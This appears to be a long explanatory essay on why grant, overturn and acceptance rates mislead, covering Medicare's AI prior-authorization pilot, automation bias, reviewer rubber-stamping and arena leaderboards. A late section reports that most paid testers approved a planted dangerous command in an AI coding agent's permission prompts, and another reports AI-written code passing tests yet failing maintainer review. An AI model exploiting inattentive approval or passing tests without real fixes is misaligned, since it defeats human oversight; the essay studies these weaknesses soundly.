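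Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution for offices where some staff are more lenient than others and cases are assigned at random. Suppose one loan officer accepts 90% of applicants and another accepts 60%. An analyst can take the lenient officer's borrowers, whose repayments are known, and have the software reject the riskiest until only 60% of the original applicants remain, then compare the default rate of those remaining with that of the stricter officer's borrowers. This comparison provides no information about the 10% of applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

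A health insurer can learn something about patients it refused, since someone refused an injection may later turn up in an emergency room. But the insurer can't see how the same patient would have fared with the injection. It is easier to establish whether the request met the insurer's written rules, because a doctor can reread the file after an approval or a refusal.

### Medicare's pilot in six states

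Medicare is the American government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, doctors seldom had to ask before giving a treatment whether the programme would pay for it, a step called prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, extended prior authorization to more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

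One technology company in each state reviews the requests with help from artificial intelligence. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS says it is running the pilot because Medicare pays doctors for each service, which encourages them to provide too many. The official notice, Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), cites an estimate that 25% of spending across the whole American health system is waste. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives a more relevant estimate, that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little or no benefit in 2022.

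The WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, whereas the regional contractors who normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that CMS had effectively transferred the authority to decide these claims from the contractors to the companies, and that this could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO said CMS should therefore have submitted the notice to Congress before the pilot began. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO made no finding that the companies were deciding badly, and said the pilot's effect on coverage decisions was unclear.

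### How a denial becomes a payment

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money from a denial only if the request fails Medicare's existing coverage rules and nobody has reversed the decision on resubmission or appeal. The company must also have sent CMS the required data. For each qualifying denial, CMS pays

benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment.

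The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that region has the treatment, including related services that doctors usually bill with it. CMS calculates it separately for each treatment, region and period.

The discount accounts for denials that would have happened anyway. If the regional contractors used to reject 3% of claims for a treatment as medically unnecessary, CMS reduces the savings it credits to the company by 3%.

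The payment rate is the company's share of what remains after the discount. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, says the share is up to 20%. For a treatment with a $1,000 benchmark, a 3% discount and a 20% share would give the company $194.

CMS adjusts the payment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions, using audits to assess accuracy. Its original plan also included a satisfaction survey of doctors and patients, with questions about whether the company replied promptly and explained its reasons clearly. Under the rules that EFF obtained, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, so the $194 would fall to about $175 at worst.

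CMS pays a company once per patient and treatment in a 120-day period, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. The request for applications also lets CMS hold the payment for up to a year while a resubmission is pending. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal over the unpaid claim, CMS takes back the company's payment.

When a doctor skips prior authorization, the calculation starts from the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim instead of from a regional average. The discount, payment rate, quality adjustment and recovery after an appeal still apply.

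A company earns nothing when a doctor decides not to request a treatment. If the company taught every doctor in its state to stop requesting treatments that Medicare doesn't cover, it would save Medicare money but lose its own income.

### When a wrongful denial pays

Let V be the payment for a denial, r the chance that a wrongful denial is reversed on resubmission or appeal, and c the extra cost of denying a request rather than granting it, including a clinician's time. Leaving aside audits, the company's expected gain from a wrongful denial is

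V × (1 − r) − c.

Taking the payment back after a reversal cancels the company's gain but adds no further loss. The company loses money on wrongful denials only if c exceeds what it expects to keep, which happens when reversals are common enough or reviews are costly enough.

Figures from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, suggest how common reversals might be. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the requests its insurers denied in 2024, and that the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. This means they reversed 9.3% of all denials at least in part. If wrongful denials in WISeR were reversed at that rate, a company would keep an average of $176 of its $194, before costs.

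A company could lose more than this, because doctors in WISeR can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* stresses that the company pays for handling every resubmission. Suppose 80% of wrongful denials were reversed and each denial cost the company an extra $40. The company would expect to keep about $39 on the $1,000 treatment, so it would lose money. It would expect to keep $776 on a $20,000 implant, for a gain of $736. The safeguard is therefore much weaker for expensive treatments.

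Appeals could also be rarer than in Medicare Advantage. Under WISeR, an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim, so a patient who goes without the treatment has no claim to appeal.

CMS could remove the gain by charging for each error that auditors found. If they checked 5% of denials, the charge would have to be about $3,520 per error found to cancel the $176 gain.

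The quality adjustment works differently, since it reduces all of a company's payments together. Suppose a company makes 10,000 correct denials at $194 each, then adds x wrongful ones and keeps 90.7% of the payments for them. If its quality score falls to the lowest level and it loses 10% of its income, it still comes out ahead when

0.9 × (10,000 + 0.907x) > 10,000,

which is true once x exceeds about 1,225. This ignores review costs, so the real threshold would be higher. But beyond the threshold, every further wrongful denial adds to the company's income without lowering the score any further.

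CMS can cut a company's payments by 10%, withhold them entirely, or remove the company from the pilot. A company with six years of possible income at stake has good reason to avoid these penalties. CMS also requires a qualified clinician to review every denial, although clinicians may defer to the software's recommendation. The calculation shows what the payment formula rewards, but a company may choose not to take advantage of it.

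### What the companies decided

EFF released about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) concluded that the pilot had caused widespread delays and denials. According to EFF, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it granted.

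Virtix's grant rate was therefore below 50%. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which reviews requests in Ohio, had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would grant every request until the software was ready. This would give it a grant rate of 100%, like system C's in the benefits office example. Neither rate measures how many of the decisions were correct. Virtix may have received many requests that didn't meet the rules, or may have denied many that did.

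Differences in the requests they review also complicate comparisons between the companies. Each company works in a different state, and only states with a regional coverage rule for skin substitutes include them in the pilot. A company that reviews many requests for a frequently abused product should have a lower grant rate than one that reviews none.

Letters from CMS are a better reason for concern than the rates. As Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told Virtix that doctors had received blank or incomplete decision letters, and that CMS had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. A doctor who receives a blank letter doesn't know what to correct before resubmitting, which weakens the main safeguard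 against wrongful denials.

The other letters were mostly about delay. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although companies were supposed to decide within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its website to doctors, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's payments. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said technical faults hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

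A grant rate that counts only decisions doesn't show delays. If a company receives 1,000 requests, grants 600, denies 200 and leaves 200 unanswered, it can report a grant rate of 75%, although it has granted only 60% of the requests. One request in the records that EFF released went unanswered for 83 days, which for a patient in pain has much the same effect as a denial.

Resubmissions also make a grant rate ambiguous. Suppose a company denies 300 of 1,000 requests, then grants 150 of those after doctors correct and resubmit them. The company granted 70% of requests at first and 85% in the end. If it counts each resubmission as a new request, it granted 850 out of 1,150, or 74%. Someone comparing two companies has to know which of these rates each company reports.

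### Fewer treatments

A grant rate also omits patients whose doctors never submit a request. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett included them by counting treatments instead of requests, in an October 2026 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they used hospital and clinic records from 2024 to June 2026 to measure how much more the number of treatments fell after the launch in the six pilot states than in the rest of the country. A nationwide decline would therefore not count as an effect of the pilot.

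Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0%, and the other listed services by 19.5%. The researchers found no significant change in services that didn't yet require prior authorization, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. That makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the decline, since a general fall in medical treatment in those states would probably have affected these services too.

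According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, the drop in injections shrank from roughly 21% in January to March to 9% in April to June, while the drop in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Delays could explain part of this. If a patient waited until April for an injection planned for February, the first quarter's count would fall and the second's would rise. Doctors may also have learned which requests would succeed.

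If the missing injections were useless, the decline spared patients the risks of an unnecessary procedure and saved Medicare money, but if the injections were necessary, it left patients in pain. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary."

CMS's best evidence that cutting treatments needn't hurt patients comes from an earlier programme that required prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. An evaluation cited by CMS found no resulting increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But the regional contractors who ran that programme earned nothing extra for denials, and ambulance rides are very different from pain treatment. For WISeR, CMS plans to track similar outcomes, along with signs that a problem persists, such as more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions, but these measures could miss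 patients who put up with the pain.

CMS also argues that it chose treatments with published coverage rules, excluded emergencies, and allowed faster reviews where delay would endanger a patient. Patients have still faced delays. In a survey of 16 Washington State hospitals cited by Hanson, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites a senator's report that nearly 100 patients in one university's medical system were waiting for injections because of the pilot.

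The pilot was still running in November 2026. In July, the Senate had voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot in place until at least 11 December. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS may add more treatments and regions.

### Exempting doctors with high grant rates

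CMS also plans to use grant rates to judge doctors. In the request for applications, it proposed to exempt doctors whose requests the company grants at least 90% of the time, and its FAQ gives 2026 as the planned start. Exempt doctors would generally not need prior authorization or face a review before payment. CMS would check periodically and withdraw the exemption from doctors who began submitting claims that broke the rules.

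The exemption would reduce paperwork for doctors who follow the rules and let reviewers spend their time on doubtful cases. CMS set the threshold below 100% because even good doctors make occasional mistakes.

However, a doctor's grant rate also depends on the company's accuracy. If a company wrongly denies 12% of eligible requests, a doctor who submits only eligible ones has an expected grant rate of 88% and will usually miss the threshold. Doctors would then be least likely to get protection from the companies that wrongly deny the largest share of eligible requests.

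The threshold is also unreliable when a doctor makes few requests. Suppose CMS judged each doctor on ten requests, and each request had an independent chance of success. A doctor whose long-run grant rate was 80% would have a 38% chance of getting at least nine granted, and one whose long-run rate was 92% would have a 19% chance of getting fewer than nine. Judging doctors on 100 requests would separate them much better, but many doctors don't perform a given procedure that often.

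The exemption would also lower the companies' grant rates without changing their decisions. Suppose a company receives 500 requests from careful doctors and grants 95% of them, and 500 from other doctors and grants 65%. Its overall rate is 80%. Once the careful doctors stop submitting requests, its rate falls to 65%. A newspaper that compared the two years might report that the share of requests denied had nearly doubled, although no patient was worse off.

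### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. KFF's figure of 80.7% for Medicare Advantage insurers covers only the small share of denials that anyone appealed, so it does not show how often the insurers' denials are wrong overall.

Out of 1,000 denials, KFF's figures imply 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 885 denials. Even if every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every unsuccessful one confirms a correct denial, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. For example, 100 denials could have been wrong, with patients appealing 93 of those and 22 of the 900 correct ones, or 600 could have been wrong, with patients appealing 93 of those and 22 of the 400 correct ones. The overturn rate is the same in both cases, although the second involves six times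 as many mistakes.

Patients and doctors are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which makes the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But people also don't appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. They may be too ill, may not know that they can, or may pay for the treatment themselves. An insurer could have a low overturn rate despite many wrongful denials if the people it wrongly refused seldom appealed.

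A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may leave a scan out of the original request and send it with the appeal. In that case, the insurer was right under its rules to deny the original request, even though the patient needed the treatment.

Federal inspectors avoided the selection problem by drawing denials at random. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*, the health department's Office of Inspector General (2022) sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coverage experts reviewed the files, and the office estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is from a different year than KFF's figures, but an error rate of 13%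 is far below an overturn rate of around 80%. Even so, if the same error rate applied to the 4.1 million requests that KFF says insurers denied in 2024, more than 500,000 of those denials would have been wrongful.

### What insurers now have to publish

American health insurers used to disclose little about their prior authorization decisions. A 2024 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health plan to publish figures on their websites every year. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. Insurers must list the treatments that need prior authorization and report the shares of ordinary and urgent requests they granted and denied, the share of ordinary requests they granted after an appeal, and the average and median time they took to decide. The rule doesn't cover drugs.

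Readers can use these figures to compare how quickly insurers decide, and to see whether one insurer's grant rate changes sharply from year to year. Comparing grant rates between insurers is harder, because each insurer chooses which treatments need permission and may combine them in a single percentage. Suppose one insurer requires permission only for an expensive operation, receives 1,000 requests and grants 800. Another receives and grants the same number of requests for the operation, but also requires permission for routine scans and grants all 9,000 of those requests. The first publishes a grant rate of 80% and the second 98%. The second insurer looks more generous, but it refuses the operation just as often and also makes patients ask permission for scans.

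The figure for appeals is also easy to misread. An insurer that matched KFF's averages would deny 7.7% of requests, and patients would appeal 11.5% of the denials and win 80.7% of the appeals. The insurer would grant only about 0.7% of all requests after an appeal. That figure mostly reflects how few patients appealed, so it doesn't show that the insurer rarely makes mistakes. The rule doesn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, which readers would need to calculate the overturn rate.

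In its request for applications, CMS required the WISeR companies to support the rule's provisions too, including those on public disclosure. But the companies reviewing requests in Oklahoma and Texas referred a reporter's questions about the data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

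## Whether a reviewer's approval shows that a decision was right

Organisations often answer doubts about an automated system by saying that a person checks its decisions. CMS, for example, requires a clinician to review each WISeR denial. An organisation can then report how often the reviewer accepts the system's decisions, but a high rate may mean either that the system is usually right or that the reviewer isn't checking.

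### A rate that rises as checking declines

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. When the reviewer examines a case, she catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct decision. If she examines every case, she rejects 80. If she approves nine cases in ten without examining them, she rejects only eight. She would also reject eight if she examined every case from a better system that made only ten errors.

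| | 100 errors, every case examined | 100 errors, one case in ten examined | 10 errors, every case examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Decisions accepted | 920 | 992 | 992 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 92 | 2 |

If e is the system's error rate, a the share of cases the reviewer examines and c the share of errors she catches when she does, then

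acceptance rate = 1 − e × a × c.

A reviewer's approval rate rises when the system makes fewer errors, but also when the reviewer examines fewer cases or gets worse at spotting mistakes. An approval rate of 99.2% shows that the system made at least eight errors in 1,000 decisions, but the actual number could be much higher.

Even the lower limit holds only if the reviewer never rejects a correct decision. If she examined every case and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct ones, her acceptance rate would fall to 87.5%, and 45 of her 125 rejections would be mistakes.

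An acceptance is strong evidence that a decision is correct only if the reviewer accepts correct decisions much more often than wrong ones. The attentive reviewer accepts all the correct decisions and 20% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 5. Before review, the odds that a decision is correct are 9 to 1, and her acceptance raises them to 45 to 1. The inattentive reviewer also accepts all the correct decisions, but he accepts 92% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.09, so his acceptance raises the odds only to 9.8 to 1.

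### Police, immigration officials and judges

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will suffer further violence. The score affects how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

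Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) uses the 95% figure to claim that officers delegate the decision to the software, and to argue that the law should require independent audits. At one point the audit changes the figure to 95% of officers, which is a different claim. If every officer assessed 100 cases and had a 5% chance of changing each score, more than 99% of officers would change at least one score.

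A New York Times investigation carried by The Star (2024) gives some evidence about the VioGén scores themselves. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those scored at low risk reported further harm. A judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 of them had been scored at negligible or low risk.

These figures are a good reason to examine the scores, but they don't show how many scores officers should have changed. A low-risk score can be reasonable even if the woman is later attacked, because low risk isn't zero risk. To judge the officers, an auditor would need to know what evidence they had when they accepted each score. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when they are busier. If so, cutting staff would raise the acceptance rate. The 95% figure describes an older version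 of the system, because Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) has announced a new platform and protocol.

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International objects that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. In an August 2025 complaint to the data protection regulator, the ICO, it argued that such "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly. The government had answered earlier criticism of the tool by saying that an official reviews every recommendation, Eastern Eye (2024) reported. A high acceptance rate couldn't settle this dispute, because it could result from either proper review or too little scrutiny.

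In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less likely to reject a figure when rejecting it takes extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and knew which were wrong. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect.

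People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). Beck and colleagues compared the groups on the same seven figures, so the supposed AI's work was identical and the acceptance rate rose because of the form people had to fill in.

A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a sign of good review either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, describes the first randomized field trial of such a tool. Judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but having the tool made no significant difference to their errors. They may have reached many of the same decisions without it, so the 70% acceptance rate doesn't mean the tool influenced 70% of cases.

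The review also describes a study of 62 judges in which some improved on the algorithm by overriding it, while others did worse. The review found no evidence that judges rely on these tools too much, and in one study the tool's influence declined over time. *Budgeting Discretion*, a 2026 study of public-service caseworkers, found that their use of discretion varied over time, so an override rate can change even if the quality of the recommendations doesn't.

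Researchers can instead measure what happens to the people affected. *Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,681 families in which child-protection teams decided whether to investigate each family. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could consult an algorithm. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital stays for injuries than children in the other families, although the overall rate of investigation was the same in both groups. This is evidence that the teams did better with the tool, regardless of how often they followed it.

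### The time spent on each case

Time records can sometimes show that a reviewer couldn't have examined the evidence. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to flag claims where the test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

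One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. A doctor who signs 50 denials this way accepts all 50, whether or not they are correct.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, so the doctors' signatures helped Cigna claim that it had complied. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

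Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of them, since software can apply a simple rule accurately in less than a second. The doctors' speed shows only that their signatures added almost no evidence that the denials were correct. Appeals would provide little more evidence, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

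In early 2022, Cigna's performance dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for requests that needed approval before treatment, according to a ProPublica follow-up republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do the work well in that time. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but spending that long on a review doesn't show that it was adequate.

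Longer reviews do not always produce better decisions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the total time participants spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, participants who took longer were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

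Training doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on faulty automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

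In ordinary review, someone who accepts the software's answer may have reached the same conclusion independently or deferred to the software. Chanda, Wies and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) by asking 46 doctors to answer questions about skin conditions before seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The doctors could then change their answers.

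The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were about 1.8 times as likely to yield to correct advice as to incorrect advice.

This ratio depended on whether the doctor thought a cited source supported the AI's answer. When doctors thought it did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time but also gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), a ratio of only 1.2. When they did not, the figures were 34% and 8%, a ratio of about 4. Acceptance was therefore better evidence that the AI was right when doctors accepted its answer without thinking a source supported it.

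These comparisons rest on few cases, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say a source supported it. Relying on sources was also generally sensible, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise.

The information on the screen can also change how well a reviewer judges the same software. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice, which again contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic-light rating that other AI models gave each answer. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

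Reviewers can also do well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction. These were 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Although the 0.2% describes the harm in this trial, the 10% is a better guide to what might happen if the AI made more mistakes.

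*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Several of the remaining studies used online workers who knew little about the task and had little reason to check carefully. Such studies may exaggerate how often professionals accept bad advice, although the trial in Pakistan shows that experts can accept it too.

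### Permission prompts and suggested code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, can ask permission before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic uses this figure to argue that many people click without reading, and that an automated check should handle most prompts instead. Someone selling a coding agent could as easily use the same figure to claim that 97% of the agent's commands are sound.

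Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than prompts. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure attention alone.

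In an experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Users approve 97% of all permission prompts. If the testers approved harmless prompts at that rate, they were only about 1.12 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one.

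The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers doing real work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Its automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but a check that blocked every command would score 100%, so that figure alone doesn't show how well the check distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

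Some coding tools suggest a few lines at a time, and their makers can count how many suggestions programmers accept. The acceptance rate helps show whether programmers want the suggestions, but they decide whether to accept them before finishing the work. Suppose a programmer accepts 40 of 100 suggestions, then deletes 15 and rewrites 10 after testing the program. The acceptance rate is 40%, but only 15 suggestions remain unchanged, and even those may contain faults that the tests missed.

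### Code that passed its tests

METR (2026) compared automated approval with the judgement of people responsible for real software projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix problems in existing projects and automated tests check their code. Developers often report the share of problems solved, and readers may take this as the share of real problems an agent could fix.

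METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, to review 296 AI-written changes across three projects. The maintainers knew that the code had passed its tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only fell short of a project's style standards, but some broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

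METR also included 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rates on the automated tests.

Dividing by 68% corrects for good changes that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones that they accept. If they accept a share b of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% implies that the share of good changes is

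(0.34 − b) / (0.68 − b).

The estimated share of AI-written changes that are good is 50% if maintainers accept no bad changes, but about 41% if they accept 10% of them. The estimate also depends on all 47 human changes being good and on reviewers accepting good AI-written changes at the same rate as good human ones. METR notes that reviewers may have recognised some of the human changes, which could have raised the 68% acceptance rate for those changes.

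METR used these results to warn against treating benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness, and didn't claim that AI agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models may do better. About two weeks before METR published its results, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because models had increasingly seen material from SWE-bench Verified in training.

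### When acceptance is informative

Defenders of reviewer acceptance rates can point out that the worst examples involve reviewers who saw the system's answer first, had little reason to look for mistakes and never had their own work checked. When an organisation changes those conditions, acceptance is better evidence that a decision was right.

In a blind review, the reviewer decides the case without seeing the system's answer. Suppose a benefits officer who is right 90% of the time decides a random selection of files afresh, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system's accuracy is q, they agree in a share of cases equal to

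0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The blind reviewer, who decides each case without seeing the system's decision, would agree with system A about 87% of the time and with system B about 56% of the time. System A is right in 96% of cases and system B in 58%. An officer who approved whatever she saw would give both systems 100%. The blind reviewer's scores are lower, but they distinguish A from B. However, her agreement rate would overstate a system's accuracy if she and the system relied on the same incorrect earnings record.

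Reviewers also need a reason to look for errors. Suppose that checking a case takes five minutes and catches 80% of mistakes. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if she would rather work an extra 62.5 minutes than miss a mistake. If the system improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases, that figure rises to over ten hours. A reviewer may therefore check less as the system gets better, and would then be less likely to notice if it got worse again.

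Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and found no consistent effect. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake will miss it even if the penalty for missing it is heavy.

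An organisation therefore also has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, for example by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. If the reviewers never reject correct decisions, dividing their rejection rate by that share gives the system's error rate. In the first example, the attentive reviewer rejects 8% of decisions and catches 80% of errors, while the inattentive one rejects 0.8% and catches 8%. Both calculations give the true error rate of 10%.

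## How easily a ranking built from users' votes can be moved

A preference leaderboard, such as Arena's, ranks systems by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The case for Arena depends on the vote totals rather than on individual votes, but several studies have found that a model can rise many places on these totals without improving.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A's score is a and B's is b, then

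P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Software finds the set of scores under which the actual votes would have been most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena then converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)).

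A model with 1,300 points should therefore win 64% of votes against one with 1,200, and 53% against one with 1,280.

The leading models are much closer than that. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place. That implies a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place. A model with a three-point lead should win only 50.4% of votes against its neighbour, and distinguishing that from a coin toss with 95% confidence would take more than 50,000 votes between the two. Arena typically has tens or hundreds of votes for each pair.

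Votes against other opponents also help determine a model's score. But even with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about six points, or two places in the ranking.

### Why other models' results matter

A model's score depends on how strong its opponents appear to be, so votes on other pairs can change it. Suppose A has won 60% of its contests with C, B has won 60% of its contests with D, and C and D have each won half of their contests with each other. If these are the only contests, A and B have the same score. If new votes then raise C's share of wins against D to 55%, C's score will be 35 points above D's and A's will be 35 points above B's, although nobody has cast another vote on A or B.

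Adding a model can also change the order of the others. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this to a link that earlier researchers found between Bradley–Terry and the Borda count. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. Ranking candidates by the average share of voters who prefer them to each rival gives the same order.

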